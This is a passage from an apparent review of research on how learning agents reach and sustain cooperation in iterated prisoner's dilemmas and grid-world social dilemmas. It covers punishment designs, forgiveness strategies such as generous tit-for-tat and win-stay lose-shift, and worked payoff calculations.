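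*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, August 2026) reports a related failure in agents with better tools. The game has the standard payoffs, but with a fixed probability, a player makes the opposite of the intended move. The agents know this error rate. They infer from each observed move what the partner meant to do, and over time they learn how the partner's intentions respond to what has happened. They choose moves partly for the expected payoff and partly for what a move would reveal about the partner.

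Without errors, pairs of these agents cooperated almost all the time, so self-play can start cooperation when agents have a reason to find out how their partner responds. Mutual cooperation fell to 80 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent, to 60 per cent at 10 per cent, and to 25 per cent at 15 per cent.

The drop after 10 per cent comes from how the agents read a defection. Let p now be an agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will keep intending to cooperate after mutual cooperation, and let ε be the error rate. When the agent sees a D, the probability that the partner meant C is

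εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the agents had learned a p of about 0.91. The formula then gives a probability of 0.52 that the move was an accident, so an agent judging by that move alone would forgive. At 15 per cent, p was lower, at 0.76, and the probability is 0.36, so the agent would retaliate.

Better inference doesn't stop the retaliation that follows when an agent mistakes an accident for hostility, because that agent then really does intend to defect. Its partner correctly infers the hostile intention and retaliates, and the first agent correctly infers that too. Each episode lowers both agents' estimates of p, which makes them less likely to forgive the next accident. The agents became bad at cooperating even though they could still tell a consistently cooperative partner from a consistently hostile one. At the highest of these error rates, they could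 do so about 97 per cent of the time over five rounds, which was as far ahead as they planned.

Agents cooperated much more when they learned more slowly. In shorter tuning runs with a 5 per cent error rate, agents that revised their model of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 16 per cent for agents that revised it every 5 rounds.

A fixed tit-for-tat partner breaks this cycle because it has no estimates to revise. It may retaliate once for an accident, but it answers the next C with C, however many defections came before. The learner's estimate of it therefore stays high enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Errors still reduced cooperation with tit-for-tat in the tuning runs, from 95 per cent without errors to 38 per cent at an error rate of 15 per cent, about the same as the 37 per cent for self-play. The difference was clear only at an error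 rate of 20 per cent, with 24 per cent cooperation for tit-for-tat and 13 per cent for self-play. The explanation is convincing, but these cooperation rates support it less strongly than the mechanism would suggest.

Near the point of collapse, the agents' initial expectations decided the outcome. Mahadew and Shock repeated the self-play runs at a 15 per cent error rate with different starting assumptions about the partner. Agents that began by expecting defection cooperated in 14 per cent of rounds, those with no particular expectation in 26 per cent, and those that expected reciprocity in 71 per cent. Two players who always meant to cooperate would reach only 72 per cent at that error rate, so the agents that expected reciprocity must almost never have retaliated. Their designers had built in that expectation before the first round.

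## Position one: open with cooperation and punish afterwards

A designer who can build an expectation of reciprocity into an agent can also build in its first move. On this view, that move should always be cooperation, and only later moves should depend on what the partner does. Two copies of such an agent never wait for each other or have to settle who leads, because both cooperate on the first move.

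The best argument for this position is that someone has to choose the opening anyway, because an agent has no history to respond to in the first round. Leaving the choice to self-play usually results in defection. An agent with a fixed cooperative opening loses some payoff against a partner that never reciprocates, but it can limit the loss by punishing afterwards.

In a grid world, the designer also has to decide which actions count as cooperation or defection and how long to punish defection. Most of the research on this position concerns these choices.

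### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich built the best-known agent of this kind, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. In a Markov game, the current state and the players' actions determine the chances of what happens next. The method is approximate because it estimates values with neural networks and simulations instead of computing them exactly.

The agent first learns two policies by self-play. It learns a safe policy in a run where each player receives only its own reward, and a cooperative policy in a second run where each player receives the sum of both rewards. The second run contains no dilemma because both players maximise the same total, as if one agent controlled both. The agent therefore learns how to cooperate without having to discover that cooperation is in its own interest.

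When it meets a partner, it proceeds as follows.

1. It starts in a cooperative phase, follows the cooperative policy and sets the partner's "debit" to zero.
2. After each step it compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference between the partner's average totals is what the partner gained by deviating.
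3. It adds this gain to the debit and keeps cooperating while the debit stays below a threshold.
4. Once the debit passes the threshold, it works out a number of steps, k, for which mutual defection would cost the partner more than α times the debit. The designer sets α above 1.
5. It clears the debit, follows the selfish policy for k steps whatever the partner does, and then returns to cooperation.

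At the standard payoffs, a partner that defects once on a cooperator gains 2 points compared with mutual cooperation, and it loses 2 points for each step of mutual defection. With a discount factor of 0.9 applied from the start of the punishment, the partner loses 2 points over one step and 3.8 over two. One step of punishment is therefore too few for any α above 1, and two are enough for any α below 1.9.

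In Coins, two of these agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 that two unconditional cooperators averaged. A partner earned 65 points against one of these agents by cooperating but only 32 by defecting.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a grim agent, which opens with cooperation but defects forever once its partner takes an action that its own cooperative policy would not have taken. Two grim agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two defectors. A player can often reach a coin by several equally good routes, and the grim agent counted every unexpected action as a defection. Opening with cooperation is therefore not enough if the agents judge each other too strictly. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids this problem because taking an equally good route gains the partner nothing and so adds nothing to the debit.

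### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a well-informed partner does best to cooperate with this agent if, in every state, the partner's value from lasting mutual cooperation exceeds its value from lasting mutual defection by more than d*/δ. Here d* is the most the partner could ever gain from a single deviation, and δ is the discount factor. At the standard payoffs with δ = 0.9, the difference is 30 − 10 = 20 and d*/δ is about 2.2, so the condition holds easily. At these payoffs, it holds for any δ above 1/2.

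The partner then maximises its total by cooperating when the agent is in a cooperative phase and defecting when the agent is punishing. To prove this, it is enough to show that no single departure from this plan, in any state, would increase the partner's total. During a punishment phase, this follows from an assumption about the game. During a cooperative phase, a departure gains the partner at most d*. Permanent defection by the agent would reduce the partner's total by more than d*, so a long enough finite punishment would too.

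The proof needs several other conditions:

- Any cooperative policy for one player must work with any cooperative policy for the other, and all such pairs must divide the total reward in the same way.
- Defecting until the punishment ends, and then cooperating, must be the partner's best reply to a punishment of any length. This is the assumption that covers the punishment phase.
- The agent must know the true values and policies, and there must be no noise.
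- The partner must be "fully omniscient", which includes knowing which phase the agent is in.

The first condition fails when there are several reasonable ways to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) built versions of the agent that maximise different measures of joint welfare. In a coin game where full cooperation benefits one player more than the other, an agent sometimes classified its partner's actions as defection and punished them, even though the partner was following another impartial standard.

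The theorem also applies to deadlock. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that if the agents start in a punishment phase, they "eventually return to a C phase". A defecting tit-for-tat player must see a C before it cooperates again, but this agent only has to count to k. Two copies that begin punishments of the same length together will return to cooperation at the same step, without either having to go first. The theorem does not guarantee a return to mutual cooperation when the copies' punishments end at different times, because it assumes a partner that knows the agent's phase, and a copy does not know it.

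It doesn't guarantee much about a waiter either. In a worked example at the standard payoffs, the agent punishes after a single defection, with k = 2, and meets waiting tit-for-tat. The agent repeats C, D, D, and the waiter, copying each move one round later, repeats D, C, D. They never cooperate in the same round, and each averages 2 points. If the threshold instead lets the first defection pass, the agent acts as a leader and the two cooperate from round 2. A cooperative opening therefore leads to mutual cooperation with a waiter only if the agent is also slow to punish.

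### Judging the partner by one's own reward

Estimating the partner's gain requires seeing its actions and simulating their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced all this with a single number, the agent's own average reward. The agent cooperates while its average is above a threshold and defects while it is not. The threshold is

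(1 − α) × (reward per step under mutual cooperation) + α × (reward per step when cooperating with a defector),

where α, now between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

Their theorem gives two guarantees. If the partner always follows a cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner holds the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more in the long run than it would under mutual defection. After a breakdown, the partner can speed up the return to cooperation by raising the agent's reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

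Neither guarantee covers two copies that are both below the threshold. At the standard payoffs with α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85. Suppose one copy defects by accident in round 5. The other's average drops to 2.4, so it defects in round 6 while the first cooperates. Both now average about 2.83, so both defect. Each then earns 1 point a round, which lowers the averages further, so neither cooperates again.

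If the same accident happens in round 6, cooperation resumes after one retaliation, with both averages at 2.86. After round 20, a single accident brings no retaliation. This is a worked example, and a more lenient threshold would prevent the deadlock. If α is above 2/3, the threshold falls below 1, and the averages eventually rise above it even under mutual defection. But an agent that lenient also tolerates much more exploitation.

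Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two designs in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The players cooperate by not scoring. Two reward-based agents playing together did this and averaged 0, while two approximate Markov tit-for-tat agents averaged −1.6 and two selfish agents −5.9. The reward-based agent did worse in a riskier version, where a player who conceded a point had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. Against a defector, it now earned 12.2 points less than a defector would have, compared with 3.1 less for approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Losses were so rare that the agent could not detect the defector in time in a game of 1,000 steps.

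### Agents that are still learning

In both designs, the agent finishes training before it meets its partner. If the agents learn while they play, an unexpected move may be exploration or a mistake by a partner that is trying to learn to cooperate. An agent that punishes every such move will disrupt the learning that punishment is meant to protect.

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, dealt with exploration by giving the agents a shared random seed, so that each knows in advance when the others will explore. At any other time, an agent that departs from the cooperative policy faces joint retaliation by all the rest. The number of retaliations is

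(payoff from defecting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cooperating − payoff under retaliation),

rounded up. At the standard payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which leaves a defector exactly as well off as a cooperator if nobody discounts. The payoffs in their own prisoner's dilemma also give exactly 1. This probably helps to explain why Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more retaliation made the method much more robust to selfish learners.

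They proved that in symmetric repeated games no player can raise its long-run average reward by switching to a different learning algorithm while the others keep this one. In their experiments, selfish learners never scored more against the algorithm than a copy of it did. The algorithm requires what they call a "relatively high level of coordination". The agents see one another's actions and rewards, share the exploration schedule and agree on whom to punish. The proof also assumes that only one agent deviates at a time.

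Clifton and Riché dropped the shared schedule in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Their agent, called learning tit-for-tat, uses a statistical test to check whether its partner is learning to cooperate. It fits two models to the partner's recent actions. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the joint reward, with an unknown amount of exploration, and the other assumes nothing about the partner's aim. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent spends the next 20-step episode trying to minimise the partner's reward.

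Pairs of learning tit-for-tat agents learned to cooperate in both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates the test and defects only when it expects to pass. They ran it in a prisoner's dilemma that paid −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. At the strictest level of proof, an exploiter that knew the test's setting averaged −0.98 over 4,000 steps, while learning tit-for-tat averaged −1.41, though the exploiter eventually settled into cooperation. A naive selfish learner did badly, but punishing it left learning tit-for-tat with low payoffs too.

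### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Most of these methods need access to the partner's rewards, at least in training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player method that uses only the agent's own reward. It replaces the partner's reward with an estimate of what the agent itself would earn in the partner's place.

The agent learns ordinary Q-values, written Q(s, own action, partner's action) for a pair of actions in state s. It also learns a model of the partner. The model compresses the partner's recent behaviour into a short summary and predicts how the partner would respond to each action the agent might take. From these two parts the agent builds two new functions:

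Cooperative Q = Q(s, own action, partner's action) + α_C × Q(s, predicted response, own action)

Defecting Q = Q(s, own action, partner's action) − α_D × Q(s, predicted response, own action)

In the last term of each, the players swap places, so the agent evaluates the situation as though it had made the partner's predicted move and the partner had made the agent's. Adding this value trains a policy that helps the partner, and subtracting it trains one that harms the partner. The swap makes sense only if both players can take the same actions and the game works the same way for both, though their payoffs may differ in size.

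In a single round of Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator pays 4, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1 and cooperating with a defector pays 0. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α_C and defecting is worth 4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 4α_C and defecting is worth 1 + α_C. In both cases, cooperating is worth more once α_C, the weight on the swapped term, exceeds 1/3. The agent then no longer faces a dilemma, much as with joint-reward training. It first cooperates because of the designer's choice of α_C, so it does not need to find out that its partner reciprocates.

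A running sum, G, decides when to switch policies. At each step the agent takes the value it would expect if the partner behaved cooperatively and subtracts the value given the partner's actual move. It uses its own cooperative policy as a stand-in for cooperative behaviour by the partner. Calling this shortfall d, the update is

new G = max(0, old G + d).

Because G cannot fall below zero, a partner can't use earlier good behaviour to offset a later defection, though it can with an agent that judges by its average reward. When G passes a threshold, the agent resets G to zero and follows the defecting policy for K steps. It does not update G during those steps, and afterwards it returns to the cooperative policy. The designer sets both K and the threshold by hand, so the method doesn't guarantee that a punishment takes more reward from the partner than the partner gained by defecting.

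Morri and colleagues tested the method against PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which here maximised only its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always followed the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round, while the PPO learner earned 3.7, close to the maximum of 4. An agent that could switch policies did far better. The table gives the two players' joint reward in three games. The third is the traveler's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by naming slightly less than the other.

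| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a switching agent, policies trained beforehand | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The result in the fourth column is more impressive because the two policies and the PPO learner were all changing at once. In ordinary self-play, an agent may lose its tendency to reciprocate before its partner has learned from it. Here the rule for switching between the two policies is fixed, so the PPO learner keeps facing a partner that punishes defection and then offers cooperation again.

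Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which a player can also zap the other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a joint reward of 14. A PPO learner paired with an agent that always followed the cooperative policy reached 18, and one paired with a switching agent reached 16. The ranking is uncertain because the spread over five runs was as much as 5 points either way. A plausible reason for the switching agent's lower result is that it attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, against 31,000 for the always-cooperative agent, and a zapped player can't clean the river, which both players need. Still, the PPO learner cleaned somewhat more when it faced the switching agent.

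Morri and colleagues also report that copies of their agent, playing each other, quickly reached the highest joint reward in all three matrix games and stayed there. But these copies always followed the cooperative policy and never switched. The experiments therefore show that unconditional cooperators cooperate with each other and that a switching agent can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but they do not include two switching agents playing each other.

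### When two copies punish out of step

Two switching copies cooperate for as long as neither punishes. A simplified calculation shows what can happen if one starts punishing by mistake, perhaps because it misread a move. Suppose each copy, while cooperating, counts the other's defections. After n defections it defects for K steps without counting, then returns to cooperating and counts from zero. In the table, n is 2, K is 4, and copy A begins an accidental punishment in step 1.

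| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | D | D | D | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C |
| B | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | D | D | D | D |

B sees two defections and starts punishing in step 3, two steps behind A. A finishes punishing after step 4 and cooperates, but B defects for two more steps. Those two defections are exactly enough to make A punish again from step 7, and the cycle never ends.

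The same thing happens whenever K is at least n. B's punishment lags behind A's by n steps, so A always sees n defections after it returns to cooperation. The cycle lasts K + n steps, and the copies never cooperate at the same time. At the standard payoffs, each copy averages (K + 4n)/(K + n) points per step, which is 2 in this example. Longer punishments bring the average closer to 1, the payoff per step from permanent mutual defection. With n = K = 1, the copies alternate as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake.

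If K is smaller than n, an accidental punishment ends before it triggers retaliation. But at the standard payoffs, such a short punishment doesn't deter defection. A partner gains 2n points by defecting n times and loses 2K points over K steps of mutual defection, so even without discounting, K must exceed n for the partner to lose points overall. Any punishment long enough to deter defection is therefore long enough to keep the cycle going. The conflict is less severe when the temptation to defect is smaller. In Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each defection gains 1 point and each punishing step takes away 2, so n = 3 and K = 2 would deter a partner without starting a cycle.

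Real agents use noisy estimates instead of exact counts, and the noise could either break the cycle or start it more often. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has the same structure, since it adds to the debit only while it is cooperating. Its copies did well in Coins, so cycles can't have dominated there. They did much worse in Peysakhovich and Lerer's riskier version of Pong, where each averaged −3.6, compared with −0.7 for unconditional cooperators and −5.8 for selfish agents. They therefore lost more than half of the gain from cooperation. Mistaken punishments are a likely cause, because large random losses make simulated gains harder to estimate. The scores alone can't show whether the punishments also triggered each other.

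Clifton and Riché's agents follow a rule that would stop the cycle. An agent announces when it is punishing, and its partner neither punishes in return nor counts those steps as evidence. In the example, B would keep cooperating through steps 1 to 4, and both copies would cooperate from step 5. The rule depends on honest announcements, because a defector that always claimed to be punishing would never face retaliation.

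Without a channel for announcements, each copy could ignore the other's defections for n steps after it finishes punishing. In the example, A would ignore B's defections in steps 5 and 6, B would return to cooperation in step 7, and the cycle would end. This rule gives a deliberate defector n more unpunished defections after each punishment, so at the standard payoffs K would have to exceed 2n instead of n.

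Another fix is for the agent that made the mistake to recognise it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a player that remembers two rounds, so it can compare what it did with what tit-for-tat required. If the two differ, it plays the opposite of the other player's last move until both cooperate again. This works when an agent slips in carrying out a move, but it wouldn't help an agent that punished because it misread its partner, since that agent would believe it had followed its rule.

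Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, offer a rule that does not require knowing who made the mistake. Their agents punish with fines, and an agent becomes less likely to fine a partner if earlier fines have not reduced that partner's defections. Two copies caught in the cycle would each see the other defect as often as before, so both would punish less and the cycle could end. An agent would also gradually stop punishing a partner that keeps defecting even when fined.

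## Position two: keep offering cooperation after mutual defection

Most repairs for the punishment cycle have one agent stop retaliating before the other does. Position two turns this into a permanent rule that an agent should sometimes cooperate after mutual defection, whatever its partner has done. A cooperative opening can prevent deadlock only at the start, because errors, misread moves and badly timed punishments can return two agents to mutual defection at any later point, and learning agents often start there. If each agent then waits for the other to cooperate, the deadlock continues even if both opened with cooperation. Some of an agent's cooperation must therefore not depend on its partner, and the designer has to decide how much.

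### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner's C, and after the partner's D it cooperates with a fixed probability q. In the notation of *Direct Reciprocity* it is (1, q), where tit-for-tat is (1, 0). The table shows how two such players move between states when q is 1/3. (The calculations for this strategy and the next are worked examples at the standard payoffs.)

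| Current state | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| DC | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

Mutual cooperation is the only state that the pair never leaves. When just one player has cooperated, its partner will cooperate next, so the pair needs a single act of forgiveness, which takes 3 rounds on average. From mutual defection, let h be the average number of rounds until both cooperate. After one round, the pair is still in mutual defection with probability 4/9, and exactly one player has cooperated with probability 4/9. Therefore

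h = 1 + (4/9) × h + (4/9) × 3,

which gives h = 4.2. At a discount factor of 0.9, two players who have just defected on each other can expect about 27.6 points each from then on, compared with 10 in a deadlock.

The rule also sustains cooperation when players make errors. If each player makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, the textbook's formula gives a long-run cooperation rate of 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two plain tit-for-tat players. The rule also works, though more slowly, when a generous player meets a tit-for-tat player who waits for the other to cooperate first. Starting from mutual defection, the pair reaches lasting cooperation after 8 rounds on average, with 3 rounds until the first offer and 5 more until the generous player forgives at the right moment.

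A player that forgives too often can be exploited. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R = 2 points, then loses R − S = 3 points in the next round if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. Without discounting, the partner gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3, the usual limit at these payoffs. A discount factor of 0.9 slightly reduces the weight of the later loss and lowers the limit to about 0.26. Two players who forgive that often take 5.5 rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

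| Forgiveness q | Average rounds to leave mutual defection | Partner's gain from one defection (discount factor 0.9) | Own payoff per round against always-defect | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.7 | −0.43 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | −0.16 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.7 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

At q = 1/3, a constant defector earns 7/3 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. But the generous agent earns only 2/3 of a point a round instead of the 1 it would earn by defecting, and this loss continues because q stays the same however long the partner defects. Over a whole game with a cooperative opening and a discount factor of 0.9, the generous agent totals 6 points against a defector, while tit-for-tat totals 9, so offering cooperation is worthwhile only if enough partners reciprocate.

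Partners that do reciprocate can also profit from another player's generosity. *Direct Reciprocity* gives the example of a generous player that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 30 per cent after its partner defects. Its partner is more suspicious, with rates of 70 and 10 per cent. The generous player averages 1.94 points a round and the suspicious one 2.57.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

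Win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) restarts cooperation without relying on chance. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

Two copies that have just defected on each other both cooperate in the next round, so neither goes first. If one copy defects by accident during mutual cooperation, both defect in the next round, which serves as the punishment, and both cooperate in the round after that.

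At the standard payoffs, that punishment is too weak. Against a permanent defector, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between C and D, so the defector alternately earns 5 and 1, averaging 3 points a round, the same as a cooperator. With any discounting, the defector does better because the 5 comes first. At a discount factor of 0.9, the defector earns a total of about 31.1, compared with 30 for cooperating.

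Cooperation is the better reply only if a round of mutual defection costs the partner more than it gained by defecting, which requires

discount factor > (T − R)/(R − P).

With T = 5, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, which no discount factor exceeds. Lowering T to 4 while keeping the other payoffs fixed reduces the right-hand side to 1/2. A permanent defector then averages 2.5 points a round before discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted total is 25.8, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

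Win-stay, lose-shift also fails to settle into cooperation with a waiter. After mutual defection, it plays C while the waiter copies its previous D. It then switches to D, and the waiter copies its C. That round earns it 5, so it stays with D, the waiter copies its previous D, and both defect again. The table compares the strategies from a round of mutual defection onwards, with T back at 5.

| Strategy | With a copy | With waiting tit-for-tat | Own average against always-defect | Defector's average |
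|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defects forever | Defects forever | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Lasting cooperation after 4.2 rounds on average | Lasting cooperation after 8 rounds on average | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Lasting cooperation from the next round | Three-round cycle, 2 points a round each | 0.5 | 3 |

### Optimistic starting values

A Q-learner that always plays its highest-valued move can't learn generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects in the same situation, but it can learn win-stay, lose-shift, which sets one move for each outcome. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that such a learner will learn win-stay, lose-shift even if it starts by always defecting, as long as its starting values are optimistic enough.

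In the theorem, the two players share one table of Q-values, with an entry for each move after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. After a move, the learner shifts the entry for that move a small step towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best move in the new situation. In the simplest version, the learner never explores. At the start, defection (D) has the higher value after all four outcomes, and the last round was mutual defection.

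The theorem cannot apply at T = 5 because the discount factor must satisfy the condition in the previous subsection. With T = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent mutual defection is still worth 10 and permanent mutual cooperation 30. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth (1 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 − 0.81), or about 19.5. These numbers set the limits on the starting values.

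| Entry | Permitted starting value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C after mutual defection | Between 10 and 19.5 | 15 |
| D after mutual defection | Above the entry for C in the same state, below the entry for C after mutual cooperation | 18 |
| C after mutual cooperation | Between 19.5 and 30 | 25 |
| D after mutual cooperation | Above the entry for C in the same state | 26 |

Learning then proceeds as follows.

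1. Both players defect and earn 1 point a round. The value of D after mutual defection falls from 18 towards its true value of 10. The value of C stays at 15 because nobody tries C. When D drops below 15, both players switch to C.
2. The next round is mutual cooperation, but D still has the higher value after that outcome, so both defect again. The pair now alternates between CC and DD. In doing so it learns that defecting after mutual cooperation is worth less than 26. This entry heads towards about 19.5, and once it falls below 25 the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation.
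3. Both now cooperate every round, and the value of doing so rises from 25 towards 30, so they have no reason to switch back.

The players never reach an outcome where only one cooperates, so defection keeps the higher value after such an outcome. The resulting strategy is win-stay, lose-shift. The number of rounds each stage takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

The first C here occurs because defection returns so little that an untested alternative eventually looks better. It doesn't depend on exploration or on evidence that the partner reciprocates. If the value of C after mutual defection had started below 10, the value of D would never have fallen far enough for C to look better. In simulations, violating any one of the assumptions kept the players from reaching win-stay, lose-shift.

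The shared table matters at least as much as the optimism. Because both players read the same values, they switch to C in the same round and neither earns the sucker's payoff, which is the main obstacle for two separate learners. The paper describes self-play as the major limitation of its analysis, but it cites simulations in which players without a shared table still cooperated most of the time while repeatedly changing strategies.

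A second theorem allows exploration. If exploration is rare enough and the learning rate small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with a probability as close to 1 as desired. "Cooperative" here includes the alternation between CC and DD in the second stage, so the theorem does not guarantee constant cooperation. In experiments with 100 runs at each setting, lower exploration and learning rates made cooperation more likely. When agents explored 20 per cent of the time, no run produced cooperation.

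A neural network's starting values cannot be set entry by entry, so the deep Q-learning experiment mentioned earlier began with 500 iterations against a random partner. A random player cooperates half the time, so training against one gives both moves higher estimated values than they would have under permanent mutual defection. The network then played itself while its exploration rate fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. After about 6,000 iterations, it reached a cooperative policy called win-stay, lose-shift.

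### Separate learners, pessimistic values and exploration

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners, each with its own table. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative only if its learned strategies led out of mutual defection and neither player was the sucker more than half the time. A pair of grim players did not count because they would never return to cooperation after a defection.

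In the main runs, every Q-value started at the value of permanent mutual cooperation. Schaefer then repeated the simulations with every Q-value starting at the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperation became less common throughout, but it still began to appear at about the same combinations of payoffs and discount factors. With these pessimistic starting values, learners can't be put off defection simply by getting less than they expected, so their first cooperative moves have to come from exploration. Optimistic starting values therefore make cooperation between separate learners more likely, but they aren't always necessary.

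The sucker's payoff also affected Schaefer's separate learners, which had more trouble reaching cooperation when this payoff was lower. The payoff does not appear in the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be a stable reply to itself, and two players with a shared table never receive it. This pattern fits the idea that getting to win-stay, lose-shift, when one player may have to cooperate alone, is harder than staying there.

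Most pairs that cooperated ended in one of three patterns: both agents always cooperated, both alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or both played win-stay, lose-shift. As conditions became more favourable, unconditional cooperation tended to replace win-stay, lose-shift. Unconditional cooperators score well together but have no protection against a partner that defects.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out which strategies remain stable when agents keep exploring. In their game, a player can give up an amount c so that its partner gains an amount b. A strategy counts as stable if, when two learners both follow it apart from occasional random moves, each finds that the move it prescribes is the better one after every outcome.

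- Always defecting is stable at every discount factor and exploration rate.
- Tit-for-tat is never stable. Against a copier, the partner's last move has no bearing on which reply is better, so a learner comes to prefer the same move in every situation.
- Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor exceeds c/((1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)), where ε is the share of rounds in which an agent picks a random move. It also requires ε to be below 1 − c/b.
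- A grim strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation is stable between a lower and an upper limit on the discount factor.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor that win-stay, lose-shift needs rises with exploration as follows.

| Share of random moves | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | None is high enough |

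With b = 2 and c = 1, it is never stable because, as at T = 5, the gain from one defection equals the loss from one round of mutual defection.

The upper limit for the grim strategy supports Position two. With b = 5, c = 1 and 10 per cent random moves, the limit is about 0.89. Above it, a player in mutual defection does better to offer C than to keep defecting, because its partner will occasionally explore C in the same round, which returns both to cooperation. Patient agents that explore therefore have a self-interested reason to keep offering cooperation.

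The stability of a strategy doesn't explain how learners reach it. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents with a discount factor of 0.999 initially preferred D after every outcome but moved to win-stay, lose-shift, even though always defecting was also stable. Geng and colleagues attribute this shift to sampling noise. Each agent updates its values from a small batch of rounds, and an unrepresentative batch can make C look better for a while. Smaller batches give noisier estimates, with noise proportional to one over the square root of the batch size.

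Noise may not have been the only cause. The exploration rate in these runs started at 100 per cent and fell to 1 per cent, so the agents first learned against partners that moved at random, much like the network in the deep Q-learning experiment. Geng and colleagues tested batch size separately, with exploration fixed at 10 per cent, and agents cooperated sooner with smaller batches, but that test used a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. Even in that game, by their formula, agents are less likely to escape mutual defection the more they lose by cooperating alone.

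They also show that optimism can produce cooperation for the wrong reason. In a single-round version of their game, where agents have no memory and defection always pays more, sufficiently optimistic learners end up cooperating most of the time. Each agent regularly updates its estimated payoff for the move it currently prefers, but rarely for the other move, so it does not learn that defection would pay more. With b = 2 and c = 1, this pattern disappears once more than about 29 per cent of moves are random. Win-stay, lose-shift does not depend on this mistake because, where it is stable, it is the better reply to itself.

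Generous tit-for-tat appears when agents choose between whole strategies instead of single moves. Geng and colleagues gave a population of learners 100 strategies of the form (p, q) and scored each by its long-run payoff against the current population. The population moved first to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, then to a generous version that forgave 24 per cent of defections. After that it cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and the reverse of tit-for-tat, and cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. As in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, this happened in a population, not in an isolated pair.

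### Starting from mutual defection in a grid world

In a grid world, an agent can cooperate a little more than its partner instead of occasionally cooperating fully. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built such an agent in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*. They first trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then mixed the two policies' action probabilities to produce any "cooperation degree" from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). They also trained a neural network to estimate the partner's degree from a sequence of game screens.

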